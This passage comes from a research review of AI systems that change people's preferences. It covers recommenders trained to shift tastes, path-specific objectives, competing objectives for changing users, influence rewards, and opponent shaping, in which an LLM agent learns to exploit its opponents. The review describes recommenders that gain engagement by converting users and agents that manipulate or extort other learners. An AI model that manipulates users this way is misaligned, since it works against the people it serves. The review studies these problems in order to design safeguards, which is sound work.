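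Users can also limit the shift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who opposes a policy but whose feed keeps showing articles in favour of it. If they don't cut back on clicking, their opinion settles somewhere between their original view and the feed's. They can instead gradually click less, just enough to keep their opinion within a fixed distance of where it started, while still enjoying the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks, with users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose. Both models use the person's original view as the reference, as the first safe shift does, but the person decides how much drift to allow. This only works if they notice the drift while it is happening. The choice model would also wrongly treat their refusal to click as a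 lack of interest.

### Recommenders built to change tastes

While some researchers try to suppress preference shifts, others train recommenders to produce them. In proactive recommendation, the platform picks a target item that a user has shown no interest in, and the system looks for a sequence of recommendations that will lead the user to it. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that wants to interest a science-fiction fan in comedy. It might recommend *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. A streaming service that had just bought a jazz catalogue would have a commercial reason to do the same for jazz.

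Much like Carroll and colleagues' method, this one trains a user simulator on logs and then uses reinforcement learning against it. The reward is the sum of the rise in the target item's predicted probability of acceptance, the rise in its rank, and the average acceptance of the items along the way. The rise in probability compares the user's predicted interest in the target after the sequence with their interest before it. It is much like the distance from initial preferences, except that training maximises it.

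Every extra item brought some reward on average, so the system at first learned to make every sequence as long as possible and nearly the same for everyone. Hou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average reward per step. They tested the corrected system on logs of film ratings, video games and books. On the film data, it multiplied the target's predicted probability by about 17, compared with about 2.4 for a version that only imitated past sequences. On the games data, the gain was a factor of about 3, and average acceptance along the way fell from 0.75 to 0.56.

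These figures come from simulators and depend on which one does the scoring. When a different simulator scored the same system, the gain on the games data shrank from a factor of 3 to about 1.2, though the film and book gains held up better. The calculation also adds each sequence to the user's history as if they had accepted every item. Carroll and colleagues instead draw each pick at random from the predicted probabilities, so some simulated users turn the comedy down. A model that reads a history in which every item was accepted will raise its estimate of the user's interest in comedy, much as it would for a person who had liked comedy all along and finally had a chance to watch some. ProRL's numbers are therefore evidence that a system can find sequences that change a model's predictions, but much weaker evidence that anyone's taste would change.

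*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) lists some reasons for guiding preferences, including getting people out of filter bubbles and placing advertisements effectively. It notes that most earlier work doesn't make clear how the targets are chosen. Its own targets are meant to make exposure fairer between items. Hou and colleagues leave the choice of target to the platform and acknowledge that such systems should respect users' interests. Their reward doesn't account for whether the science-fiction fan wants to like comedies. Ashton and Franklin would have the recommender find that out first.

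## Removing the incentive, and choosing the baseline

A penalty on preference shifts leaves the incentive to cause them in place. The recommender can still gain engagement by changing its users' preferences, so the designers have to set the penalty high enough to outweigh that gain. They could instead leave the gain out of the recommender's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train a system this way.

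When a user takes up jazz after a concert, as in section 7, a recommender penalised for any change in their preferences has an incentive to keep recommending their old music. A recommender that isn't rewarded for changing preferences can recommend jazz.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning designers can't easily write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily push it somewhere bad. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Everything else in the environment is the *robust* state, which for a recommender might include the bandwidth its videos use, since a company knows what that costs.

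A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or nobody may trust the designers to write one down. Sometimes designers can't enforce a reward. For example, if the delicate state is the code that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the code also escapes the punishment for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system earned money for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

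A recommender can gain clicks by changing users' opinions, the delicate state here, even when the reward formula leaves them out. The designers therefore have to remove the causal path from recommendations to clicks that runs through those opinions.

### Scoring an action without its effect on the user

The method uses the causal influence diagrams from section 4. Designers cut some of the arrows in the diagram, then calculate how much an action changes the reward if its influence can travel only along the remaining arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined this quantity, called a path-specific effect, in 2001. Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow that carries the action's influence into the delicate state, whether directly or through the robust state.

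The resulting *path-specific objective* is to choose the action a that maximises

E[Σₜ R(Sₜ(a), Zₜ(ā))]

where Zₜ(ā) is the delicate state as it would have been at step t if the agent had taken a default action ā, and Sₜ(a) is the robust state that follows from action a, given that delicate state. (The path-specific effect also subtracts the total reward under the default action. That amount is the same whatever a is, so it doesn't affect the choice.) In the edited diagram, no path runs from the action through the delicate state to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

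For example, suppose a user clicks on 30% of politics items and 28% of gossip items. Each gossip item raises the chance of a click on the next one by 2 percentage points, but the user's interest in politics never changes. Over thirty items, gossip brings 17.1 expected clicks and politics 9, so a long-horizon recommender serves gossip. With the user's interests held at their present level, thirty gossip items would bring only 8.4 expected clicks, so a recommender trained on the path-specific objective serves politics.

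Without further assumptions, no experiment on real users can measure this quantity beyond a single step. A platform can show someone an article and see what they click on next week, but it can't also see what they would have clicked on if reading it hadn't affected their interests. Farquhar and colleagues compute the objective in a simulation, where they can set the user's interests directly. A company would need a model of its users, and errors in that model would cause errors in the objective.

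### Stand-ins for the untouched user

The designers also have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed without the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to do it:

- A **policy baseline** uses a policy that the designers trust. They simulate how the delicate state would change under it. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation of the whole system.
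- A **state baseline** uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, which works if the designers know that rule.
- A **fixed state** holds the delicate state where it is. This works if designers can record it and don't expect it to change much.

The estimate must not depend on the action being judged, even indirectly, because that would restore the path the designers removed. If they used the delicate state that actually results from the agent's behaviour, they would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning again.

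Some earlier remedies are versions of this method. Rewarding a recommender by a frozen model of the user's preferences, as section 4 described, amounts to using a fixed state as the baseline. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment, is roughly a policy baseline in which users in other copies stand in for the untouched users. But the copies become less alike over time, which makes those users poor substitutes. Each learner also eventually returns to the same copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

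### Barging someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and gets a small reward. The short path is quicker, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. The delicate state in this game is the person's position.

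| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and collects 10. With a fixed state, the path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed where they are. The short path then counts as blocked even after barging, so that plan is worth nothing. The agent takes the long path, which is worth 1.

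In a game this simple, designers could subtract a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent's total would then be −1 and the path-specific agent's would be 1. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalty only to check the result, since the path-specific objective is meant for cases in which nobody knows the right penalty. They also point out that the desired agent earns a reward of 1 instead of 10. They don't count this as a failure, though a company that sells engagement might.

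They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged the person by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43 without the penalty for barging and 0.9 with it. An agent that ignored the change and always tried to take the long path would have averaged less with the penalty, because it would have been penalized for its accidents without getting the larger reward.

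### The news site again

Farquhar and colleagues also reran the simulated news site from section 3, where population-based training had increased the drift in users' interests. They changed only the scores that decide which recommenders to copy, calculating each score as if users' interests had followed one of the three baselines.

The fixed state was the interests that users started with. The policy baseline used the interests that random recommendations would have produced. The state baseline used the interests that users would have if each type of user grew slightly fonder of its favourite type of article at every step.

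Over 100 random seeds, all three versions ended with less drift in interests than ordinary population-based training, at similar accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift but don't state the size of the reduction.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' loyalty, which determines how often each type visits, as part of the robust state, because they consider it fine to win loyal readers by serving them well. Loyalty drifted about as fast as before. A recommender could therefore still gain by drawing in the readers it finds easiest to predict, one of the two kinds of shift that Krueger and colleagues worried about. Anyone who thinks it wrong to shape the audience this way would have to class loyalty as delicate too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding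 what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

Context swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Later, moving between copies improved accuracy by keeping the recommenders from overfitting to any one copy, and interests ended up drifting more than without swapping.

Interests drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes more drift whether or not it gains from that drift.

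### When having no incentive isn't enough

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

In the gossip example, a small change in the user's starting interests would make them unstable. If the user had started by clicking on 32% of gossip items instead of 28%, the path-specific recommender would have valued thirty gossip items at 9.6 clicks and thirty politics items at 9, so it would have served gossip every time. The user's interest in gossip would have risen to 90%, the same as under a recommender that planned the change, even though the rise would not have increased the path-specific recommender's score.

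Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that does harm, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no good way to prove that a state is stable. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward program that engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand influence from many directions. But they note that political preferences could be unstable if the content someone finds most interesting, given their current worldview, also radicalises them.

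In the experiment on X in section 5, the shift in opinions may well have been a side effect of ranking posts by short-term responses. If so, political opinions are less stable than this hypothesis suggests, although the shift was small.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues respond by defining the incentive more broadly. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every policy that is best under it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Side effects count, so the user who started at 32% would be a case of incentivised influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that many real domains don't appear to be stable, and cite the rerun of the news site as a demonstration. But that drift is built into the simulation, so the rerun shows that instability is possible but provides little evidence of how common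 it is.

### Eight ways to judge the outcome

Choosing a baseline also means deciding which of a person's preferences should have authority. A fixed state measures the system against what the person wants now, and a policy baseline measures it against what they would have wanted under some other policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives by whose ratings each one counts and what a system that followed it perfectly would do.

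They test the objectives on several small examples, including the cases of Bob, whom conspiracy content can convert, and the recommender that can choose between news and clickbait. Another example adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate each step of his new life at −10.

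The table gives the best policy under each objective over several steps when Bob starts unconverted. Where several policies tied, Carroll, Foote and colleagues listed the one that seemed least desirable.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
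| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
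| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait, then news once the user is disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, compared with doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

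Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Training a chat assistant on human feedback is close to the final-reward objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This objective rewards converting Bob even if the system acts for only one step. Learning someone's preferences and then training a system to satisfy them is close to the initial-reward objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues group the path-specific objective with natural shifts, though its fixed-state version is nearer to initial reward. Their example of a privileged reward is a proposal to judge AI by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

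Initial reward and natural shifts, the two objectives that ignore the system's effect on the person, protect Bob but fail with clickbait. With the invented numbers from section 2, scoring every item by the trusting user's responses gives 30 clicks for ten clickbait items and 20 for ten news items, so the system serves clickbait. The real user clicks 3 times and then stops, but would have clicked 20 times on news. These objectives remove the bad incentives to influence people, but they also remove an ordinary long-horizon recommender's reason to avoid disillusioning them.

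### Lock-in and the poet

Judging by initial preferences can also keep people from changing, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it always shows him conspiracy content. If he later recovered by chance, the system would keep showing it to him and convert him again. Relearning his preferences from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob, once converted, would say he wants to stay as he is.

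A system can also lock in preferences by actively blocking experiences that would change them. In another example, a robot and a person cook together in a video game. The person at first likes only delivering plates of soup, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. A robot that optimises for the person's initial preferences has an incentive to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, because they might come to like it and then deliver fewer plates. It would block them even when adding the onion would raise the pair's joint score.

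The poet example shows that judging a system by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to drive the person away from them. Derek's initial ambition counts at every step, so the system keeps encouraging him after he has become a poet and come to hate it. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system. His life could be arbitrarily bad by the ratings he gives at the time.

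### Influence that every self accepts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a criterion that allows some influence without deciding which version of a person is right. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every cognitive state θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person would rate it in state θ. The ParetoUD objective picks a policy that meets this condition and that no other such policy improves on, meaning that none is at least as good by every set of ratings and better by at least one.

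The criterion can recommend real help. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook, Taylor as a teacher and the undecided Taylor disagree about which career is better, but all three think that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

For Bob, it permits only inaction. Showing him a single conspiracy item in ten steps lowers the total by 110 under original Bob's ratings and raises it by 200 under converted Bob's, so original Bob vetoes any plan that includes such an item. Diana, whose trainer can nudge her to exercise, has the same payoffs, so the tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Adding more possible versions of a person adds more vetoes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only option left, and suggest that this could be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

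Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard this as a decisive weakness. Doing nothing always passes the test, so they expect the criterion to recommend it in most real cases, and they conclude that robustness alone makes alignment trivial. Taylor's case is an exception, but a very convenient one, because it has one outcome that everybody rejects.

Requiring agreement among a person's possible selves can also permit influence that leaves the person less happy. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. But Charlie's own rating at each step would fall from −1 to −5, since he is now anxious and still missing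 his target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe the example as implausible and the result as hard to assess. It does show that agreement among possible selves can leave out what it is like to be the self that the system creates.

### Why a clean solution may not exist

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful, and that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal when preferences change. One argument is that any general rule based only on payoffs must treat Bob and Diana alike, because their payoffs are identical. If a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, the rule will be wrong about one of them. Designers can choose a suitable rule for each example by hand, but a social media feed affects people's hobbies, politics and travel plans all at once.

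One objection is that the payoffs leave out the information that distinguishes the two cases, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues partly agree. Their model lets people rate the system's actions but not the change from one self to another. If Diana could say that she wants to become someone who exercises, and Bob that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, the two cases would no longer be identical. They suggest adding such meta-preferences, which Ashton and Franklin also want recommenders to respect. But they think it will be very hard in practice to collect everything relevant.

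Another hope is that better methods could uncover a single true set of preferences behind each person's changing ones, but the two ways Carroll, Foote and colleagues see to do this both have problems. Researchers could correct people's answers for every bias, but nobody has the model of human bias this requires, and earlier work shows that such a model can't in general be learned from behaviour alone. Or they could ask people in ideal conditions, but on one philosopher's account, an ideal judge must know and perceive everything.

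Because they also assume throughout that the designers know every version of the person and how each arises, better data wouldn't remove the difficulty. But they tested eight objectives on a handful of invented examples. One counterexample shows that an objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in a particular product. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their verdicts are open to dispute. They count encouraging Derek as a mistake, but someone whose greatest ambition is poetry might want that help whether or not it made them happy.

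They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They describe a practical choice between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which favours doing nothing, and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable, at the risk of getting them wrong.

### What a fixed or natural baseline can still offer

A defender of the fixed baseline can reply that many of its failures come from never updating it. The path-specific agent in the barging game uses the person's position at each decision, which is why it adapts when they fall into the river. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine a system that replans at every step using the person's current preferences. In the clickbait example, it disillusions the user once and then serves news, which gets 12 clicks instead of 3. It stops encouraging Derek once he is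 unhappy, but the example implies that his ambition then returns, so it would start again. If Bob recovers by chance, it stops showing him conspiracy content.

Updating has a drawback, though. If Bob is already converted, a system that starts from his present preferences keeps showing him the content because he now wants it. A natural baseline recalculated at every step has the same effect, even though Bob would recover if the system did nothing. A baseline that starts before his conversion would protect him, but for someone who had changed their mind for good reasons, it would ignore what they had learned. Designers therefore have to decide how far back the baseline should reach, because the mathematics doesn't determine the answer.

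The fixed baseline also addresses the case of the robot that blocks the onions. That robot uses the person's old ratings but predicts their behaviour from their real, changing preferences, so it gains by preventing a change. Under the path-specific objective, it would also predict from fixed preferences. In those predictions, putting an onion in a pot doesn't affect how many plates the person delivers later, so the robot has no reason to block the onions. The person's preferences may still change, and the robot can then adapt.

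One objection to a natural baseline is that using it means giving up on helping people become better than they would have been alone. Its defenders can reply that they accept this loss to avoid having to decide what "better" means. They can also choose a different default, since a policy baseline may use any policy the designers trust. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. The system could then teach someone to love chess, but only because the designers had already decided that a tutor's influence is good.

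Doing nothing isn't a clear default for a recommender, because every feed shows people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll, Foote and colleagues treated serving news as inaction, reasoning that a recommender based on users' votes would probably serve it anyway. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Moving targets and limits on influence

Preferences also change when no AI system is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which judgements an AI should follow when a person's moral judgements change over time. A later answer probably deserves more weight if it reflects more deliberation, but designers might want to ignore a change made for no good reason. Some people may not have settled views yet, and for them the paper suggests presenting more scenarios and waiting. Such changes are a problem for any fixed baseline, because a single measurement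 might record an opinion that the person would have revised the following week.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the objection to whole societies. It argues that an assistant strongly tied to its users' past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as the world changes. Regularly updating the preferences would help, but it brings back the problem of converted Bob, since the system may have helped cause the change it then treats as new information.

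Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence people but limit how much. Their proposal is to maximise an estimate of a person's well-being subject to several constraints. One is that the system mustn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Another is that the person should endorse the outcome when they look back at the end. Converted Bob would happily do so, and the constraint that would protect him is *bounded influence*:

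Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, and d is a distance measure. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps may not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ.

A limit on preference change covers side effects, so it would stop the user's interest in gossip from climbing to 90% whether or not the recommender gained from it. But the incentive remains below the limit, and if changing people increases the score, a system trained well enough will change them as much as the limit allows. The path-specific objective removes the incentive but doesn't limit how far people drift. Designers could use both, since both need a baseline and a model of the user.

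The formula has two weaknesses as written. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the total gap from the baseline at step t. With a δ of 0.05, a system could move someone by 0.05 in one day but never by 0.06, even over a year. The formula also compares averages, so if a designer computed it across a mixed group of users, a recommender that pushed left-wing users to the left and right-wing users equally far to the right could pass with a distance of zero. Calculating the distance for each user before averaging would fix this.

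Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and haven't tested it. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the limits for later work. They acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline helps to limit manipulation but fails when a person's existing path is itself harmful, as in addiction. An app would use up its influence budget by helping someone stop gambling, but could leave them to gamble without using any of it.

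## What carries over to rewards for influencing other agents

A recommender changes its users to get more clicks, so designers can try to reduce the reward it gets from the change. In the multi-agent case from section 1, designers reward the change itself. Jaques and colleagues tested this bonus, the influence reward, only on artificial agents in small games, so most of the comparison with recommenders is inferred from how the two rewards work.

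### The influence reward

Call the agent that receives the bonus the influencer and the agent it affects the partner. At each step, the influencer's total reward is

r = αe + βc

where e is the ordinary reward from the task, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designers choose. (This β is unrelated to the one in the choice model.) With one partner, the influence reward is

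c = D[p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s)], summed over the influencer's possible actions a′

Here a is what the influencer did, b is what the partner does, and s is the situation as the partner sees it. The left-hand side is the partner's probability of each action given what the influencer did. The right-hand side averages those probabilities over everything the influencer might have done, weighting each alternative by how likely the influencer was to choose it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measured in nats. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. With several partners, the influencer gets the sum of the separate rewards.

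Suppose the influencer can signal L or R and sends each half the time. The partner goes left with probability 0.9 after L and 0.1 after R, so on average it goes left half the time. After an L, the influence reward is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

and it is the same after an R. The table compares this partner with three others. The last column shows the most the influencer could earn per step if the designers instead paid it 1 point whenever the partner went left.

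| Partner | Goes left after L | Goes left after R | Influence reward | Best score paid for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the signal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Does the opposite | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Always goes left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the signal and picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A partner who always goes left produces the highest score when the reward is for "left", but produces no influence reward, because the signal doesn't change what the partner does. A partner who does the opposite of the signal produces as much influence reward as one who follows it.

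The influence reward also depends on how often the influencer sends each signal. If it always sent L, there would be no alternatives to average over and the reward would be zero, however faithfully the partner followed. If it sent L 90% of the time, each L would earn only about 0.02 nats and each R about 1.24, for an average of 0.15. An influencer therefore has a reason to vary its behaviour, even when the task would reward doing the same thing every time.

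### A settled user and a responsive partner

Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. This is the uncertainty about the partner's action without the signal, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. In the example, it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The reward is highest when the partner's action is hard to predict without the signal but easy to predict with it.

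In Russell's argument, a recommender gains from any user who is easy to predict. The simulated recommender in section 4 earned most from users with a strong, settled taste for one side. An engagement reward therefore favors settled users, while the influence reward favors responsive ones. A system that could change people would push them in different directions under the two rewards.

An influencer gets more reward if its partner comes to depend on its signals. A partner that follows the signal 60% of the time yields a reward of 0.02 nats per step, and one that follows it 90% of the time yields about 18 times as much. Oberman's AI adviser in section 3 also gained from its users' reliance, but only because reliant users gave it higher ratings. With an influence reward, the influencer would be rewarded for the reliance itself. It would also be rewarded for disrupting a good habit. If a partner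 has learned to always take the safe path on the left, the influencer gets no reward until the partner stops always taking that path.

This resembles the recommenders in section 7 that designers built to change tastes. Those recommenders are rewarded for moving a person towards a target item, whereas the influence reward is given for movement of any kind.

### Apples, a river and a locked box

Jaques and colleagues used two games in which five agents collect apples, each worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy agents exhaust them. In both games the agents all do better if they all cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the holding back to others.

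In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward. Groups with these influencers eventually collected significantly more in total than ordinary groups. They also beat groups whose members could see one another's actions but got no bonus, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gain. In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A partner that couldn't see that part of the map could infer from the influencer's movement that an apple was there. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

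In the second experiment, each agent could also send a symbol that the others saw at the next step. Self-interested agents usually fail to learn to use such a channel. When agents were rewarded for influencing others through their messages, groups learned faster and collected more. In Cleanup, the best setting gave no task reward to the part of the network that chose the messages.

Calculating the bonus in the first experiment required direct access to the partners' policies. In the third experiment, each influencer learned a model of the others from their past actions and used it to estimate its effect on them. These groups also outperformed the previous best method, which let agents see one another's rewards.

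In a small extra test, one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open it or keep eating apples, which never run out. An ordinary agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward rose sharply when it did.

The designers chose the weight on the influence reward by searching over many settings, testing each with five random seeds, and reporting the best. The results therefore show that some weight helps in these games, but not that every weight would. In the first Cleanup experiment, the best setting also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced. Training rewarded those agents for being responsive, so their behaviour is weaker evidence that the influence was useful to them.

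### Influence that doesn't help the partner

In the box example, an agent could also earn the bonus without cooperating. The formula rewards letting the partner out because that changes what the partner does, but shutting a free partner in would change it too. An agent that could do both might earn a bonus each time it locked or unlocked the box. It would have some reason to leave the partner free in between, because a trapped partner can't respond to anything else.

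Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer than influence through actions. A listener can ignore a message, and only task reward trains its choice of actions, so it should respond to messages only when they help it. In their runs, an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of steps, which fits a listener that pays attention selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents who were influenced more often also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Some of this correlation may exist because successful training could improve both communication and rewards.

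They also note that speakers in their games had no reason to lie, because the same agents met repeatedly and a liar would lose its influence. In a single encounter, a false message can be as influential as a true one.

One alternative is to change what counts as influence. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) reward the influencer for bringing each teammate's estimate of the reward it can still collect closer to a target. The target is a revised estimate, made from the reward the teammate has just received and its estimate at the next step. The influencer learns to reduce the squared gap between estimate and target while also pursuing its own reward.

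In a task where two agents must push a heavy box to a wall together, their method scored 146.66 on average, compared with 86.67 for the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. In another task, where the agents use switches to open doors and must both reach the same room, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25%. The full method also gives bonuses for trying unfamiliar combinations of actions, which matter a lot when rewards are rare, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the new measure of influence.

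The new measure has a weakness that recalls Russell's argument, since a small gap means that a teammate's prospects are predictable, whether or not they are good. A teammate stuck in a corner with no reward would soon correctly predict zero, and its gap would disappear. In the team games Fayad and Ibrahim designed, the influencer's own task reward discourages this, because the influencer needs its teammates to succeed.

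Another option is to reward each agent for the others' rewards. Jaques and colleagues also tried this, and it raised the group's total, but the shares were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, no solution with a total above 20 gave every agent a positive score. An agent can earn a bonus for the group's total by doing all the cleaning itself, or by leaving it to another agent that will.

### Agents that shape how others learn

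The influence reward concerns what a partner does next. A recommender that converts Bob gains from what he will want later, and the closest multi-agent relative of that strategy is *opponent shaping*, in which an agent benefits by changing how another agent learns. (The "opponent" may be a partner, since the term covers any other learner.)

The first such method was LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though the other agent would stay as it is. A LOLA agent instead raises

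V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step, and η is the step size. Because V₂ also depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can change its own policy to shift the other agent's learning in its own favor. In Bob's case, Δθ₂ corresponds to the change in his preferences after he sees conspiracy content.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Naive learners learn from each other to defect. If a LOLA agent answers defection with defection, the other agent will learn that it scores higher by cooperating, which benefits the LOLA agent. Pairs of LOLA agents learned behaviour consistent with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, in 81% of runs.

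| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In this case the shaped agent also benefits, since the naive agent does better against LOLA than against another naive agent, though it gains 0.45 while LOLA gains 0.71. The LOLA agent earns only the ordinary rewards of the game, with no influence reward, and influence is a means to those rewards, as it is for a recommender.

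LOLA requires the other agent's policy and learning rule. In a harder game in which two agents collect coloured coins, LOLA agents cooperated by taking coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate each other's policies from past moves, the share fell to about 60%.

Later methods did not need a formula. In model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), the shaper plays many episodes while the other agent learns between them, and its training score covers the whole sequence. M-FOS deliberately uses an outer loop that spans the changes a learner causes, which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* treated as a hazard. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), M-FOS agents found zero-determinant extortion without help, a strategy theorists had described only in the previous fifteen years. The extorting player ties the two scores together so that the other player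 can earn more only by giving the extorter an even larger gain.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied opponent shaping to a language model with two billion parameters. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent learned after every episode, while the shaper learned only at the end of the trial, from its total reward. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. In a control test, giving a naive learner a summary of past moves did not make it an effective shaper.

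The table gives average rewards per round. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve. Matching pennies is purely competitive. In the stag hunt, the players get the largest reward only if both choose to hunt the stag.

| Game | Each player without shaping | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
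| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing, leaving the opponent cooperating for almost no return. The simulated recommender in section 4 also gave up some immediate reward to prepare its users, but it made them keener on what it later served them.

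If the opponent had always defected, it would have earned at least 1 per round whatever the shaper did, about ten times its actual score. Training on its own reward didn't protect it, presumably because it no longer tried defection often enough to discover this. Jaques and colleagues' argument about messages also relies on the partner's own reward to protect it. The partner is at less risk in their case because a message can't change its payoff directly, but a partner that learns badly could still follow bad advice for a long time.

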